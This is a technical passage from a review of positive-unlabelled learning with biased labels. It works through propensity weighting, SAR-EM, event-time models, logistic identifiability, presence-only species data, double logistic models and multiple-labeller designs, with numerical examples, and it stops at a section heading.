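If we know e(x), and it is never zero for a positive, we can simply divide q(x) by it. We can also use it during training. A labelled item with a propensity of 0.25 stands for four positives, three of which are hidden among the unlabelled items. Causal inference often handles such cases by weighting each observed item by one over its propensity. That is not enough here, because negatives have no chance of a label and so there are no observed negatives to weight. The method in *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* counts all unlabelled items as negatives and then subtracts the hidden positives. With ℓ₁ and ℓ₀ as the losses for a true 1 and a true 0, each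 item contributes

- if labelled: ℓ₁/e + (1 − 1/e)·ℓ₀
- if unlabelled: ℓ₀

A true negative always contributes ℓ₀, as it should. A true positive has a label with probability e, so its expected contribution is

e·[ℓ₁/e + (1 − 1/e)·ℓ₀] + (1 − e)·ℓ₀ = ℓ₁ − (1 − e)·ℓ₀ + (1 − e)·ℓ₀ = ℓ₁

The average over all items is therefore an unbiased estimate of the loss on the true labels, for any classifier. This estimate is the backward correction of Patrini and colleagues with a = 0 and b = e(x). In the fourth cell, 27 people have a label and 73 don't. Dividing 27 by 0.3 gives 90 positives, and the negative weights remove 63 of the 73 apparent negatives, which leaves 10, the correct number.

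Small propensities make the estimate noisy. The contribution of a true positive with propensity e has variance (ℓ₁ − ℓ₀)²·(1 − e)/e, and the factor (1 − e)/e rises from 2.3 at e = 0.3 to 99 at e = 0.01. The paper's bound on the sampling error depends only on the largest possible loss and the number of items. Because it omits the factor 1/e, the bound is too optimistic when some propensities are low.

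Wrong propensities cause a bias that more data will not remove. If the true propensity is e and the assumed one is ê, the method counts e/ê positives for each real one. Only the propensities of positives matter, since negatives never receive a weight. Underestimating a propensity does more damage than overestimating it. In the fourth cell, an assumed propensity of 0.4 gives 67.5 positives, while 0.2 gives 135, which is more than the 100 people in the cell.

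A similar problem arose in research on tagging documents and products with labels from lists of hundreds of thousands. Annotators check only a few tags per item, so many correct tags are missing. A widely used formula calculates each tag's propensity from how often the tag occurs. In *On Missing Labels, Long-tails and Propensities in Extreme Multi-label Classification*, Schultheis, Wydmuch and colleagues (2022) used this formula to estimate the share of a classifier's top suggestions that are correct (its precision). On one Amazon data set the estimate was 326%. Researchers usually divide the estimate by the highest value any classifier could have scored on the same data. Here that gives a plausible 30%, but Schultheis and colleagues note that it also hides the evidence that the propensities are wrong.

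### Restricting the features that drive labelling

Learning the propensity along with the classifier requires some restriction on the propensity. *Beyond the Selected Completely At Random Assumption* proposes that e depends on only some of the features, the propensity attributes, and that the learner knows which ones. This is plausible if, for example, the other features were collected after the labelling, or if they are raw sensor readings that a human labeller could not interpret.

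If the propensity attributes take only a few values, we can split the data into one group for each combination. The propensity is constant within a group, so SCAR holds and we can use any of the earlier estimators to estimate the group's label frequency. But each group needs its own certain positives. Suppose labelling depends only on health insurance, with a propensity of 0.8 for insured people and 0.5 for uninsured people. Suppose also that the highest chance of disease is 90% among the insured and 60% among the uninsured. The estimators would return propensities of 0.72 and 0.30. For two people who each have a 50% chance of disease, the estimated chance would be 56% if the person is insured and 83% if uninsured.

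In general, the restriction determines η only up to a factor k(x) that may depend on the propensity attributes. If η also depends on other features, the restriction rules out swapping η with the propensity. It does not rule out the trivial solution e′ = 1, because a constant depends on no features. Weng and Engelhard's claim that the restriction resolves the lack of identifiability is therefore too strong, unless something else fixes the scale, such as irreducibility within every group.

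Splitting the data also becomes impractical with many attributes and impossible with continuous ones. The paper's practical method, SAR-EM, fits one classifier f and one propensity model e to all the data, using expectation–maximisation:

1. Train f with the unlabelled items as negatives, giving both classes equal total weight. Use its predictions as first guesses of which unlabelled items are positive, and fit e to these guesses.
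2. For each item, calculate the probability z that it is a true positive. For labelled items z = 1. For unlabelled items z = f·(1 − e)/(1 − f·e).
3. Refit f with every item entered twice, as a positive with weight z and as a negative with weight 1 − z.
4. Refit e to predict which items carry a label, giving each item the weight z, so that likely negatives hardly count.
5. Repeat steps 2 to 4 until both the likelihood and the propensity model stop changing. The likelihood alone is not a good signal, since it can level off while the propensities are still moving.

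With the true values f = 0.9 and e = 0.3, step 2 gives an unlabelled person in the fourth cell a probability of 0.63/0.73, or 86%, of being positive. This is correct, since 63 of the 73 unlabelled people in the cell are positive.

The advantage of fitting all groups together rather than separately is that, if most groups contain certain positives, a smooth propensity model can apply what it learns there to the groups without them. The paper offers this as an intuition, without a proof. In *AUC Maximization from Biased Positive-unlabeled Data with Confidence*, Kumagai, Iwata and colleagues (2026) say that EM methods for this problem still lack guarantees of finding the true classifier. They count among these the method of Gong, Wang and colleagues (2021) in *Instance-Dependent Positive and Unlabeled Learning with Labeling Bias Estimation*, which also maximises a joint likelihood.

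In the tests of SAR-EM, the experimenters added four artificial binary features to eight standard data sets and used two or all four of them to set propensities between 0.2 and 0.8. SAR-EM was given the list of features that set the propensities. It ranked significantly better by AUC than KM2 and TIcE, which assume SCAR, and than training that treated unlabelled examples as negative. That simple approach sometimes beat the SCAR methods, which are designed to classify the right share of the population as positive. When the wrong examples make up that share, the SCAR methods add false positives to the false negatives.

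The mean squared error of the estimated propensities was often very close to zero, and it was below 0.1 on all data sets but one. An error below 0.1 is a weak standard, because guessing 0.5 for every example would be off by at most 0.3, which gives a mean squared error of at most 0.09.

*PUe* (2026) warns that a propensity model that is too flexible can also fail by giving estimates close to 1 for labelled items and close to 0 for unlabelled ones. The weighted loss then gives each labelled item a weight of about one as a positive and about zero as a negative, which is nearly the same as treating all unlabelled items as negatives.

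### When the features determine the class

Gerych and colleagues ask what we would have to assume about the data to identify the propensity e if it could be any function of x. They prove that irreducibility, which was enough under SCAR, is no longer enough, and neither is the stronger assumption that some region contains only positives. In such a region η = 1, so q equals e. Under SCAR, e would have that same value everywhere, but when e can vary with x, we learn its value only inside the region.

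Only the strongest of the assumptions commonly made in PU learning is enough to identify the propensity e(x). This assumption, which Gerych and colleagues call local certainty, is that the true class is a function of x, so η is always 0 or 1. It can be realistic for photographs, since one can usually tell from the pixels whether an object is in the picture. Under this assumption, e(x) = q(x) for every positive, and q(x) = 0 for every negative. One can therefore train a classifier to predict which items carry a label and use its output as the propensity.

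The assumption makes identification easy with unlimited data, because an item is positive exactly when its chance of a label is above zero. With a finite sample, one has to distinguish positives that rarely get labels from negatives that never do. If the classes do overlap, the method treats every input that is sometimes positive as always positive. In the four-cell example, it would return the last row of the table, where all 400 people are positive.

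Gerych and colleagues tested the local-certainty method in two sets of experiments. In the first, they divided positives into 20 bins by their distance from the average positive and gave each bin a random propensity between 0.1 and 0.9. On images from the PASCAL VOC collection, the method's estimated propensities had a mean absolute error of 0.13, compared with 0.20 for SAR-EM and 0.30 for a constant propensity. In the second, they made the classes overlap and tied the propensity to the class probability. They describe the method as robust because its propensities were still second best, but the classifiers trained with those propensities did much worse. On census data about adults' incomes, the error rate was 75%, compared with 25% to 27% for the other methods that let the propensity vary. In the original version of that data set, 24% of people are positive, so calling everyone positive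 would give about the same error rate.

### Labelling that follows the class probability

Another approach is to restrict how e relates to η. Labellers may find obvious cases, such as an object in the foreground of a photograph, more easily than borderline ones, such as a blurred object behind it. *Learning from Positive and Unlabeled Data with a Selection Bias* (Kato, Teshima and Honda, 2019) assumes only that inputs more likely to be positive are also more likely to be labelled. Under this assumption, all solutions again rank the inputs in the same order. The paper's method learns a score that ranks inputs by class probability, and needs a threshold to turn the score into a classifier.

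The assumption holds whenever e rises with η, or falls slowly enough that their product still rises. It fails in the four-cell example, where the fourth cell has a higher η than the third but a lower q. Diseases that keep the sickest people away from doctors could produce this pattern.

A common order is not enough to identify the probabilities, even if some inputs are certain positives. Gerych and colleagues show this by splitting q into two powers of itself. A slightly adjusted version that keeps η′ = 1 at the highest value of q, called k, is

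η′ = (q/k)^(1/N) and e′ = k·(q/k)^((N − 1)/N)

For any N of 1 or more, the product η′e′ equals q, and η′ rises with q. An input whose chance of being labelled is a quarter of the highest has a probability of being positive of 0.25 if N = 1, 0.5 if N = 2 and 0.63 if N = 3. The case N = 1 is SCAR, since e′ is then the constant k.

Gerych and colleagues' second route is to assume N = 2, or in their terms that the propensity is proportional to the class probability, e = k·η. Then q = k·η², and therefore

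η = √(q/k) and e = √(k·q)

As under SCAR, k is the largest value of q, provided that some inputs are certain to be positive. Flagging every input with η above 0.5 requires a threshold on q of k/2 under SCAR, but k/4 under this assumption. In experiments with labels generated this way, the method had the smallest propensity errors on all the benchmark data sets, and its classification error on the income data was 25%. But PU data cannot show whether N is 1, 2 or some number in between.

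A related proposal, *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* (2022), gives both factors a logistic form.

Teisseyre, Martens and colleagues (2025), in *Learning from biased positive-unlabeled data via threshold calibration*, learn a classifier by calibrating a threshold instead of estimating propensities. Their method combines results from robust statistics with a new assumption about the labelling mechanism. They show that this assumption is more general than several common ones, though it still concerns labels that nobody has recorded. They report better predictions and shorter run times than earlier methods.

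### Constant propensity within clusters

Biologists can crystallise small, rigid proteins more easily than large, flexible ones, so small proteins are over-represented in the Protein Data Bank. Here the positives seem to fall into groups with different chances of a label, and the chance may be roughly constant within each group. Jain, Delano and colleagues (2020), in *Class Prior Estimation with Biased Positives and Unlabeled Examples*, build a method on this idea. They make three assumptions:

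- The labelled positives and the full set of positives are mixtures of the same groups in different proportions.
- The groups occupy separate regions of the feature space.
- The negatives are irreducible with respect to each group, so that every group contains inputs arbitrarily close to certain positives.

Given the groups, the class prior is provably identifiable. The method resembles splitting by propensity attributes, but it has to find the groups itself. It clusters the labelled positives, assigns each unlabelled item to the nearest cluster and runs an ordinary SCAR estimator within each cluster. The overall prior is the average of the cluster estimates, weighted by each cluster's share of the unlabelled items. For example, if one cluster holds 60% of these items and 20% of them are positive, and the other holds 40% and 50% of them are positive, the overall prior is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 ×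 0.5 = 0.32.

Jain and colleagues tested this on 12 data sets in which they had sampled positives at a different rate from each cluster. The mean absolute error in the prior was 0.158, compared with 0.228 for the same estimator without clustering. When the method was given the true clusters, the error fell to 0.090, so much of the remaining error came from finding the wrong clusters. The test favoured the method, because the same clustering algorithm had generated the bias. On data without any bias, clustering raised the error from 0.087 to 0.118, a modest increase to accept when the labels might be biased.

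The choice of estimator within the clusters also mattered. With Elkan and Noto's method, which assumes separable classes, the correction did not always help.

### What joint training finds in practice

Weng and Engelhard tested directly whether joint training finds the right solution when follow-up ends too early. Some people with autism are not diagnosed until adulthood, so a child without a diagnosis when the records end may be negative, or positive but not yet diagnosed. Statisticians call such a child's outcome censored. Diagnosed children are the labelled positives, the rest are unlabelled, and the propensity is the probability that a positive child is diagnosed before the records end.

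In the baseline simulation, each of 4,000 patients has four features. The first two determine the chance of being positive, and the other two determine the time of diagnosis. Censoring times are random and unrelated to the features. Half of the patients are positive, and half of the positives have no diagnosis when their records end. Weng and Engelhard ran two versions of SAR-EM, both with a classifier that could use all four features. The propensity model could also use all four in the full version, but only those that influence labelling in the restricted version.

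The table gives the average AUC against the true labels over ten runs, for five of the 13 settings. "Constant" is a PU method that assumes SCAR, and "event times" is a model that also uses the dates of diagnosis. The oracle, a logistic regression trained on the true labels, scores 0.90 in every setting.

| Setting | Labels at face value | Constant | SAR-EM, full | SAR-EM, restricted | Event times |
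|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Baseline | 0.81 | 0.83 | 0.57 | 0.90 | 0.89 |
| Diagnosis time unrelated to features | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.24 | 0.90 | 0.90 |
| 80% of positives censored | 0.78 | 0.73 | 0.49 | 0.83 | 0.63 |
| High-risk patients diagnosed later | 0.75 | 0.79 | 0.43 | 0.90 | 0.88 |
| Censoring time depends on features | 0.75 | 0.72 | 0.90 | 0.90 | 0.59 |

In the baseline, the full version did far worse than ignoring the bias. Its results also varied widely between runs, with a standard deviation of 0.18, compared with 0.01 for the restricted version. Weng and Engelhard also measured how well the propensity model's output predicted the true class, and found that in the full version the propensity model had often learned to predict the class in place of the classifier.

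They trace this to the two refitting steps. The propensity model learns from the recorded labels, which are fixed, so it quickly fits whatever features predict a label, including those that make someone positive. The classifier learns from the probabilities z, which are estimates that keep changing, and it explains only what the propensity model hasn't.

The AUC of 0.24 comes from the setting where SCAR holds and the simplest methods match the oracle. Simply swapping the factors would make the classifier's output constant and give an AUC of 0.5. A value well below 0.5 means the classifier ranks most positives below most negatives. This can happen if the propensity model overshoots, so that its propensities rise faster than q. With a true label frequency of 0.5, the four cells have q = 0.05, 0.15, 0.30 and 0.45. Propensities of 0.06, 0.2, 0.5 and 0.9 fit these exactly if η′ is 0.83, 0.75,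 0.6 and 0.5, which reverses the true order.

The full version matched the oracle in one setting, where features also determine the censoring time. A user with only PU data could not tell whether their data came from that setting.

The restricted version's results are impressive, but they are limited evidence of identification for two reasons. First, a high AUC does not show that the probabilities are right. Second, in the setting where high-risk patients are diagnosed later, the published design makes labelling depend on the same two features as the outcome, so restricting the propensity model to those features cannot rule out an exchange. The restricted version still reached 0.90 there, while the full version reached only 0.43, so something else must have led training to a good solution, perhaps the starting point or the kind of functions that the networks learn most easily.

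The same pattern appeared in data on 10,000 real patients, half of them with diabetes. Weng and Engelhard kept the true diagnoses for testing and hid some of them in training, using artificial diagnosis and censoring times. In some settings the times depended on income and education, which are weakly related to diabetes, and in others on age and body mass index, which are strongly related to it. The restricted version had an AUC of 0.82 in six of seven settings and 0.80 in the other, and was best or tied for best in all seven. The full version scored between 0.54 and 0.65. Here too, the experimenters knew which features drove the labelling because they had chosen them.

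### Event times and other records

Often nobody can name those features. For example, Weng and Engelhard's last data set contains the health records of 33,137 children, 1.28% of whom had an autism diagnosis by the cut-off date. An algorithm had condensed each child's records from before age two into 256 numbers, and nobody can tell which of these numbers influence the time of diagnosis.

The dates of diagnosis can then replace the restriction on features. A mixture cure model combines a classifier with a model of how long a diagnosis takes in people who will eventually get one. If T is the time of diagnosis and C the time when the records end, the propensity is

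e(x) = P(T < C | y = 1, x)

so it can no longer be just any function of x. It has to agree with the observed timing.

The timing is informative because diagnoses eventually stop. Suppose that 12% of people with the same features have a diagnosis after five years, 18% after ten and 20% after fifteen, with no more after that. The curve levels off at η = 0.2, and those who remain undiagnosed are negative. If the records end after five years, the curve is still rising, and we can't tell whether it would level off at 15% or 50%. Identification therefore requires follow-up that covers the latest diagnoses. In the simulations, the event-time model's AUC dropped from 0.89 to 0.63 when 80% of the positives were censored.

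On the autism data, a flexible neural network that predicts the time of diagnosis in discrete steps did best, while a cure model with a rigid formula for the times did poorly. PU methods that don't use diagnosis dates fell in between, but still clearly beat treating unlabelled children as negative. Weng and Engelhard tested the methods on children with records beyond the age of nine and counted those without a diagnosis as negative. Some of these children may yet be diagnosed, so the test labels may also contain errors. Weng and Engelhard recommend a restricted propensity model when the features that drive labelling are known, and event times only when those features are unknown and labelling is clearly selective.

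Other records can reveal the propensity more directly. Chang and Wiens (2024), in *From Biased Selective Labels to Pseudo-Labels*, study diagnoses that depend on a laboratory test, where untested patients count as negative. If the test is accurate, only patients who are both tested and ill get a positive label. The probability of a positive label is again a product of two factors, but hospitals record who was tested, so a separate model can learn the testing probability. Their method fits this model first and keeps it fixed while training the classifier, so the two models cannot swap factors. It still learns nothing about the kinds of patients whom doctors never test.

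Kumagai and colleagues assume instead that each labelled positive comes with a confidence score, such as a radiologist's rating of how likely a scan is to show cancer. If the score equals η(x), then e(x) = q(x)/η(x) for every labelled item. For a labelled person in the fourth cell, a score of 0.9 and a q of 0.27 give the correct propensity of 0.3. Kumagai and colleagues prove that the best ranking stays the same even if the scores are systematically too high or too low, as long as a higher score always means a higher probability. The most direct source of extra information is a second measurement of the true class, as in *The Label Is Not the Disease* (2026), which compares recorded diagnoses with assay results.

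## Identification that rests on the form of the model

Without a second measurement, a learner can still restrict the classifier itself. Logistic regression assumes that the log-odds of the true label, log(η/(1 − η)), are a linear function of the features. With a single feature, this means

η(x) = σ(β₀ + β₁x), where σ(z) = 1/(1 + e^(−z))

If β₁ is positive and the flip rates are constant, q(x) follows an S-shaped curve that levels off at a on the left and at b on the right. If the data reach both ends, the flip rates are the lowest and highest values of q, as with anchor points. The logistic form also helps when the data stop short of the ends, because the shape of the curve's middle determines where it would level off.

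To see why, write u for the true odds, e^(β₀ + β₁x). Any other pair of flip rates that fits the labels implies the odds

η′/(1 − η′) = [(a − a′) + (b − a′)·u] / [(b′ − a) + (b′ − b)·u]

The odds of a logistic classifier must be a constant times a power of u. If a′ < b′, the fraction has this form only when a′ = a and b′ = b, and four different values of x are enough to rule out every other pair.

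In the four-cell example with flip rates of 0.1 and 0.7, suppose the true log-odds equal a risk score, which is −2.20, −0.85, 0.41 and 2.20 in the four cells. Treating the labels as correct gives log-odds of −1.66, −0.94, −0.16 and 0.58. These do not lie on a straight line against the score, because the slope between successive cells is 0.53, 0.63 and then 0.41. Only the true flip rates give a straight line, even though no cell's class is certain. But if the cells were categories with no position on a scale, each would have its own parameter and the logistic form would not rule out any flip rates.

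### Misclassified binary choices

Econometricians know this model from the work of Hausman, Abrevaya and Scott-Morton (1998) on misclassified binary choices. In their notation, the probability of a recorded 1 is

α₀ + (1 − α₀ − α₁)·F(β₀ + β₁x)

where α₀ is a, α₁ is 1 − b and F is a curve that the analyst chooses. The condition α₀ + α₁ < 1 is the familiar a < b. Maximum likelihood can then estimate the error rates and the coefficients together.

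The two usual choices for F are the logistic function and the cumulative normal distribution (the probit). They are so similar that the choice seldom matters in ordinary regression, but here it directly affects the estimated error rates. Suppose that every label is correct, that η is logistic with β₀ = 0 and β₁ = 1, and that x takes the values −3, −1, 1 and 3. A probit model with flips fits these data perfectly, with an estimated flip rate of 2.3% in each direction. If the true curve were a Cauchy distribution function, which approaches its limits much more slowly, a logistic model would fit the same four points with flip rates of 9%. In both cases, the estimated flips reflect the tails of the true curve rather than labelling errors.

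### When positives are rare

In PU data, where a = 0 and b = c, the logistic form gives

q(x) = c·e^(β₀ + β₁x) / (1 + e^(β₀ + β₁x))

If positives are rare at every x, the denominator is close to 1 and

q(x) ≈ (c·e^β₀)·e^(β₁x)

We can then estimate β₁ and the product c·e^β₀ from the labels, but learn hardly anything about c itself, because halving c and doubling e^β₀ leaves the curve almost unchanged. The table compares c = 0.8, β₀ = −6 and β₁ = 1 (setting 1) with c = 0.4, β₀ = −5.32 and β₁ = 1.02 (setting 2).

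| x | η, setting 1 | η, setting 2 | q, setting 1 | q, setting 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.25% | 0.49% | 0.198% | 0.195% |
| 1 | 0.67% | 1.34% | 0.535% | 0.535% |
| 2 | 1.80% | 3.63% | 1.439% | 1.451% |
| 3 | 4.74% | 9.45% | 3.794% | 3.780% |

If the four values of x are equally common, the prevalence is 1.9% in the first setting and 3.7% in the second. Yet the chance of a label differs between the settings by at most 0.015 percentage points at any value of x. Separating the settings by two standard errors would take about eight million records.

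Even that many records would help only if the logistic form were exactly right. The labels from setting 1 also fit c′ = 0.4 perfectly if the log-odds rise by 1.004, 1.012 and 1.033 from one value of x to the next, instead of by 1. So the only evidence against a label frequency of 0.4 is that it requires the log-odds to curve slightly, when we have assumed that they are linear in x. The form is more informative when positives are common. With β₀ = −1.5 in setting 1, q would reach 65% at x = 3, and no label frequency below that could fit.

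### The dispute over presence-only data

Ecologists have argued at length about this problem in presence-only data, which combine places where somebody recorded a species with random "background" places where it may or may not live. These are two-sample PU data, so without further assumptions they determine η only up to a constant factor.

Lele and Keim (2006), in *Weighted Distributions and Estimation of Resource Selection Probability Functions*, use the form of the model to find that factor. They study which places animals use, given a sample of used places and a sample of available ones. Each used place contributes

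log η(x) − log(average of η over the available places)

to the log-likelihood. Multiplying η by a constant changes both terms equally, so the likelihood cannot distinguish two models that are proportional to each other. Lele and Keim's condition is therefore that the chosen family contains no two proportional models. An exponential model fails, because changing its intercept multiplies the whole function by a constant. A logistic model passes, unless all the features are categorical.

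In simulations with two normally distributed features, Lele and Keim's estimates were nearly unbiased. Their variance was only somewhat larger than that of estimates from a logistic regression fitted with labels for the unused places as well. On GPS data from mountain goats in British Columbia, the logistic model fitted better than the exponential one.

*Likelihood analysis of species occurrence probability from presence-only data* (2012) uses conventional likelihood methods to argue that the probability of occurrence is identifiable if the records are a random sample and the species is equally easy to detect everywhere. The paper criticises Maxent, a popular program for mapping species, for producing an index instead of this probability. On data from the North American Breeding Bird Survey, Maxent's predictions were far below those of a logistic regression that used both presences and absences.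 *Bayesian Modeling and MCMC Computation in Linear Logistic Regression for Presence-only Data* (2013) reports estimates that were comparable to those from a model given the prevalence, and significantly less efficient only in samples of under 1,000.

Critics doubt that such estimates are reliable on real data. *Bias Correction in Species Distribution Models* (2014) cites Ward and colleagues (2009) and Hastie and Fithian (2013) as finding that the estimates can be highly variable and sensitive to minor errors in the model's assumed form. In *A machine learning method for estimating the probability of presence*, Wang, Samarasekara and Stone found that Lele and Keim's method often fails even when its condition holds.

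Fithian and Hastie (2012), in *Finite-sample equivalence in statistical models for presence-only data*, object to estimating a probability of occurrence because it depends on the size of the plot. A species is more likely to be somewhere in four hectares than in any one of them. They argue that presence-only data reveal only relative intensity, meaning how much denser a species is in one kind of place than in another. Plot size also matters for identification, because the logistic form can be exactly right for at most one plot size. If η is logistic for one-hectare plots and neighbouring plots are independent, the probability for four similar hectares is 1 − (1 − η)⁴, which is not logistic.

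Some models return an absolute figure that may mean little. For example, Fithian and Hastie showed that a standard Poisson model's estimate of total abundance always equals the number of presence records in the data set.

Sólymos and Lele (2015), defending the method in *Revisiting resource selection probability functions and single-visit methods*, point out that the condition still allows a fairly flexible class of functions. But this doesn't answer the critics' main objection, because a family can satisfy the condition and still contain models that are almost proportional, such as the two settings in the table. Lele and Keim also simulated their data from the same logistic form they then fitted, so their simulations don't test what happens when the form is slightly wrong.

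The two sides agree that Maxent needs a figure for prevalence or abundance from outside the data before it can give probabilities, but they disagree about whether an assumed curve can replace that figure. It might for a common species with a wide range of habitats, but for a rare one the estimate would depend almost entirely on the assumed curve.

### Two logistic functions

When the propensity also varies with the features, one can give it a logistic form too. This is the double logistic model:

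q(x) = σ(β₀ + βᵀx)·σ(γ₀ + γᵀx)

The first factor is η and the second is e. *Double logistic regression approach to biased positive-unlabeled data* proves that q determines the two functions, but not which one is η and which is e. The logistic form therefore rules out rescaling the factors.

Writing A and B for the two linear expressions shows why:

1/q = (1 + e^(−A))(1 + e^(−B)) = 1 + e^(−A) + e^(−B) + e^(−A−B)

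Exponentials with different slopes are linearly independent, so the sum determines which two expressions it contains. But swapping A and B leaves the sum unchanged, so we cannot tell from it which of them describes the class.

Rejchel, Teisseyre and Mielniczuk (2023), who all worked on the earlier paper, write in *Joint empirical risk minimization for instance-dependent positive-unlabeled data* that the parameters are not unique when both functions belong to the same parametric family. This is compatible with the theorem, because any shared family allows the two functions to be exchanged, and for logistic functions the theorem leaves no other ambiguity. The exchange appears in the theorem but not in the earlier paper's abstract, which describes the parameters as identifiable.

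Other families of functions can be less identifiable. If both functions were exponential, their product would be e^(A+B), and the data would determine only the sum of the coefficients. Logistic functions are nearly exponential when positives are rare and few of them have labels. The theorem still holds in that case but has little practical use.

Both papers choose between the two orders by assuming that the coefficients of η are larger in total size than those of e. Rejchel and colleagues concede that nobody can verify this assumption in practice. Whether it holds also depends on the units of the features. Suppose, leaving the intercepts aside, that the coefficients of two features are 2 and 1 for η and 1 and 1.5 for e. The totals are 3 and 2.5, so the rule gives the right order. Measuring the second feature in units ten times as large changes the coefficients to 2 and 10 for η and 1 and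 15 for e. The totals are then 12 and 16, so the rule gives the wrong order.

### Fitting both functions

The obvious method maximises the likelihood of the recorded labels over both sets of coefficients. It performed worse than the earlier paper's other proposal, the two-model method, probably because the likelihood has many local maxima. The two-model method alternates between two easier problems:

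1. Fit η to all items, counting each unlabelled item as part positive and part negative, as Elkan and Noto do.
2. Collect the labelled items and the unlabelled ones with a high estimated η, and fit e to predict which of these carry a label.

Rejchel and colleagues' method, JERM, fits η by minimising the loss on the recorded labels while holding e fixed. It then fits e on a set of likely positives. This set contains the labelled items, their nearest unlabelled neighbours (called spies), and every other unlabelled item that is more likely to be positive than the least likely spy.

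Treating the two functions differently leads the algorithm to a single answer, but that answer is still not identifiable, because the exchanged solution fits the labels equally well. The accompanying theorem does not establish identifiability either. It proves that the expected loss on the recorded labels approaches its minimum, which the exchanged solution also attains. The bound behind the theorem is also loose. With 100 features of unit scale, a search radius of 1 and 90% confidence, it requires about 47 million items to guarantee an excess loss below 0.1.

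The earlier paper compared six methods on two artificial and eight real data sets. When the propensity was constant, the two-model method had the highest accuracy on six of the ten and the probabilities closest to the reference on eight. The reference probabilities were the true ones for the artificial data and those from a logistic regression trained on the true labels for the real data. When the propensity was logistic, Gong and colleagues' method ranked best on accuracy and the two-model method ranked best on probabilities. A crude version that sets the propensity halfway between the estimated q and 1, and never refits it, did surprisingly well and ran about 20 times faster on the largest data set.

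Rejchel and colleagues used 20 data sets and four ways of assigning labels. The table shows how often JERM won, drew and lost on balanced accuracy when 30% of positives had labels. A draw means the averages differed by no more than the methods' combined standard deviations.

| Propensity | Labels at face value | SAR-EM | Gong and colleagues | Gerych and colleagues | Two-model method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
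| Constant | 19–1–0 | 17–3–0 | 1–18–1 | 8–10–2 | 3–12–5 |
| Logistic | 20–0–0 | 18–2–0 | 3–16–1 | 13–7–0 | 14–6–0 |
| Cauchy | 20–0–0 | 18–2–0 | 1–17–2 | 13–5–2 | 9–11–0 |
| Tenth power of logistic | 19–1–0 | 18–2–0 | 3–17–0 | 11–9–0 | 15–5–0 |

JERM clearly improves on treating the labels as correct, even when the propensity isn't logistic. Its results are hard to distinguish from those of Gong and colleagues' method, which assumes the same double logistic model.

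Neither set of experiments tests the exchange under difficult conditions. Rejchel and colleagues gave the propensity the same feature coefficients as the class, changing only the intercept and the curve. Unless the propensity is constant, it therefore rises with the modelled class probability, and exchanging the two functions would not change the ranking of items. The earlier paper's artificial data with logistic propensities have the same property, and in its most extreme setting the two functions are identical. Weng and Engelhard's simulations were a harder test because the class and the labelling depended on partly different features. In those simulations, unrestricted joint training often learned the wrong function.

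### Weakening the assumed form

Sang, Sun and colleagues (2026), in *Modeling positive and unlabeled data with a generalized additive density ratio model*, ask how much of the linear form is necessary. They keep SCAR, but replace the straight line for each feature with an arbitrary curve:

log(p₁(x)/p₀(x)) = α + u₁(x₁) + u₂(x₂) + …

By Bayes' rule, the log-odds of the true label have the same additive form. Sang and colleagues prove that the class prior and all the curves are identifiable if at least two features have an effect. With one feature, identification fails because moving some positives into the negative class only changes the curve.

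Two yes-or-no features show why the second one helps. Suppose the odds of being positive are 1 to 4 for someone with neither feature, and each feature multiplies them by 4. Then η is 0.2 with neither, 0.5 with either one and 0.8 with both. If half of the positives have labels, q is 0.10, 0.25, 0.25 and 0.40, and 1/q is 10, 4, 4 and 2.5. Under the additive form, the products of opposite corners must be equal once we subtract 1/c from each number:

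(10 − 1/c)(2.5 − 1/c) = (4 − 1/c)(4 − 1/c)

The squared terms cancel, leaving 9 = 4.5/c, so c = 0.5. A method that looks for certain positives would have returned 0.40. The example also shows that Lele and Keim's exclusion of purely categorical features is too broad, because it applies if every combination of categories has its own parameter but not if the effects are additive.

The result still depends on the features not interacting. If people with both features had a 70% chance of being positive instead of 80%, the same calculation would give c = 0.39. If they had a 90% chance, it would give 0.68. The model fits perfectly in each case, so the error can't be detected from the labels.

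Sang and colleagues estimate the curves by approximating them with splines (smoothly joined polynomials) and derive confidence intervals for the class prior. In their simulations and data analyses, the method performed as well as the linear model when that model was correct and clearly better when it was not.

### Flexible networks

A neural network classifier usually ends in a logistic function too, but this only keeps its output between 0 and 1. The log-odds that enter the function can depend on the features in any way. For any a′ and b′ inside the rectangle of solutions, the required log-odds are

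log[(q(x) − a′)/(b′ − q(x))]

and a sufficiently flexible network can learn them as easily as the true ones. Because it can combine all the features freely, it is in the same position as Sang and colleagues' model with a single feature. The authors of the double logistic paper suggest combining their two-model method with neural networks. The algorithm would still run, but the identifiability theorem would no longer apply.

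Holding most of the network fixed restores the logistic form but gives no reason to believe that form is correct. For image data, Rejchel and colleagues fitted logistic functions to 512 features from a network that others had already trained. Identification then depends on the log-odds being exactly linear in those features. If training can also change the features, it can make the log-odds of any solution inside the rectangle linear in them.

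## Several biased labels for the same item

If several people label the same items, how often they agree depends on their flip rates. Their agreement is therefore evidence about those rates, and a learner that uses it can do without assumptions about the classifier's form. It must instead assume that the labellers' errors are independent of each other given the true label. *Surrogate Representation Inference for Text and Image Annotations* (2025) requires that people who code texts make mistakes independently of each other, and that a text influence their coding only through its true label.

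### Counting equations and unknowns

With k labellers, each item has one of 2ᵏ label patterns. The data determine the share of items with each pattern. These shares add up to 1, so they give 2ᵏ − 1 equations. The 2k + 1 unknowns are the prevalence π and two flip rates for each labeller.

| Design | Equations | Unknowns |
|---|---|---|
| One labeller, one population | 1 | 3 |
| Two labellers, one population | 3 | 5 |
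| Two labellers, two populations with different prevalence | 6 | 6 |
| Three labellers, one population | 7 | 7 |
| Four labellers, one population | 15 | 9 |

Hanada and Futami give an example in which the records of two labellers are not enough to determine their rates a and b. Half of the items are positive. Both labellers record 1 for 31% of the items and both record 0 for another 31%, and each of the two kinds of disagreement occurs for 19%. These records fit a = 0.1 and b = 0.9 for the first labeller with a = 0.35 and b = 0.65 for the second, but they fit equally well with a = 0.3 and b = 0.7 for the first and a = 0.2 and b = 0.8 for the second.

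The two designs in the table with as many equations as unknowns have a single solution under mild conditions, though equal numbers do not guarantee one in general. Hui and Walter (1980) published the result for two populations, for diagnostic tests. The model for three or more labellers goes back to Dawid and Skene (1979).

Positive-unlabelled data need only two labellers. If neither ever marks a negative, there are three unknowns, π, b₁ and b₂, and two labellers supply three equations. Every item the second labeller marks is then a true positive, so the share of those items that the first labeller also marks is b₁. Ecologists estimate animal populations in the same way, by marking animals and recapturing them. The calculation works separately at every x, so it also covers propensities that vary with the features. However, it overestimates b₁ if both labellers find the same easy cases.

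### From agreement rates back to flip rates

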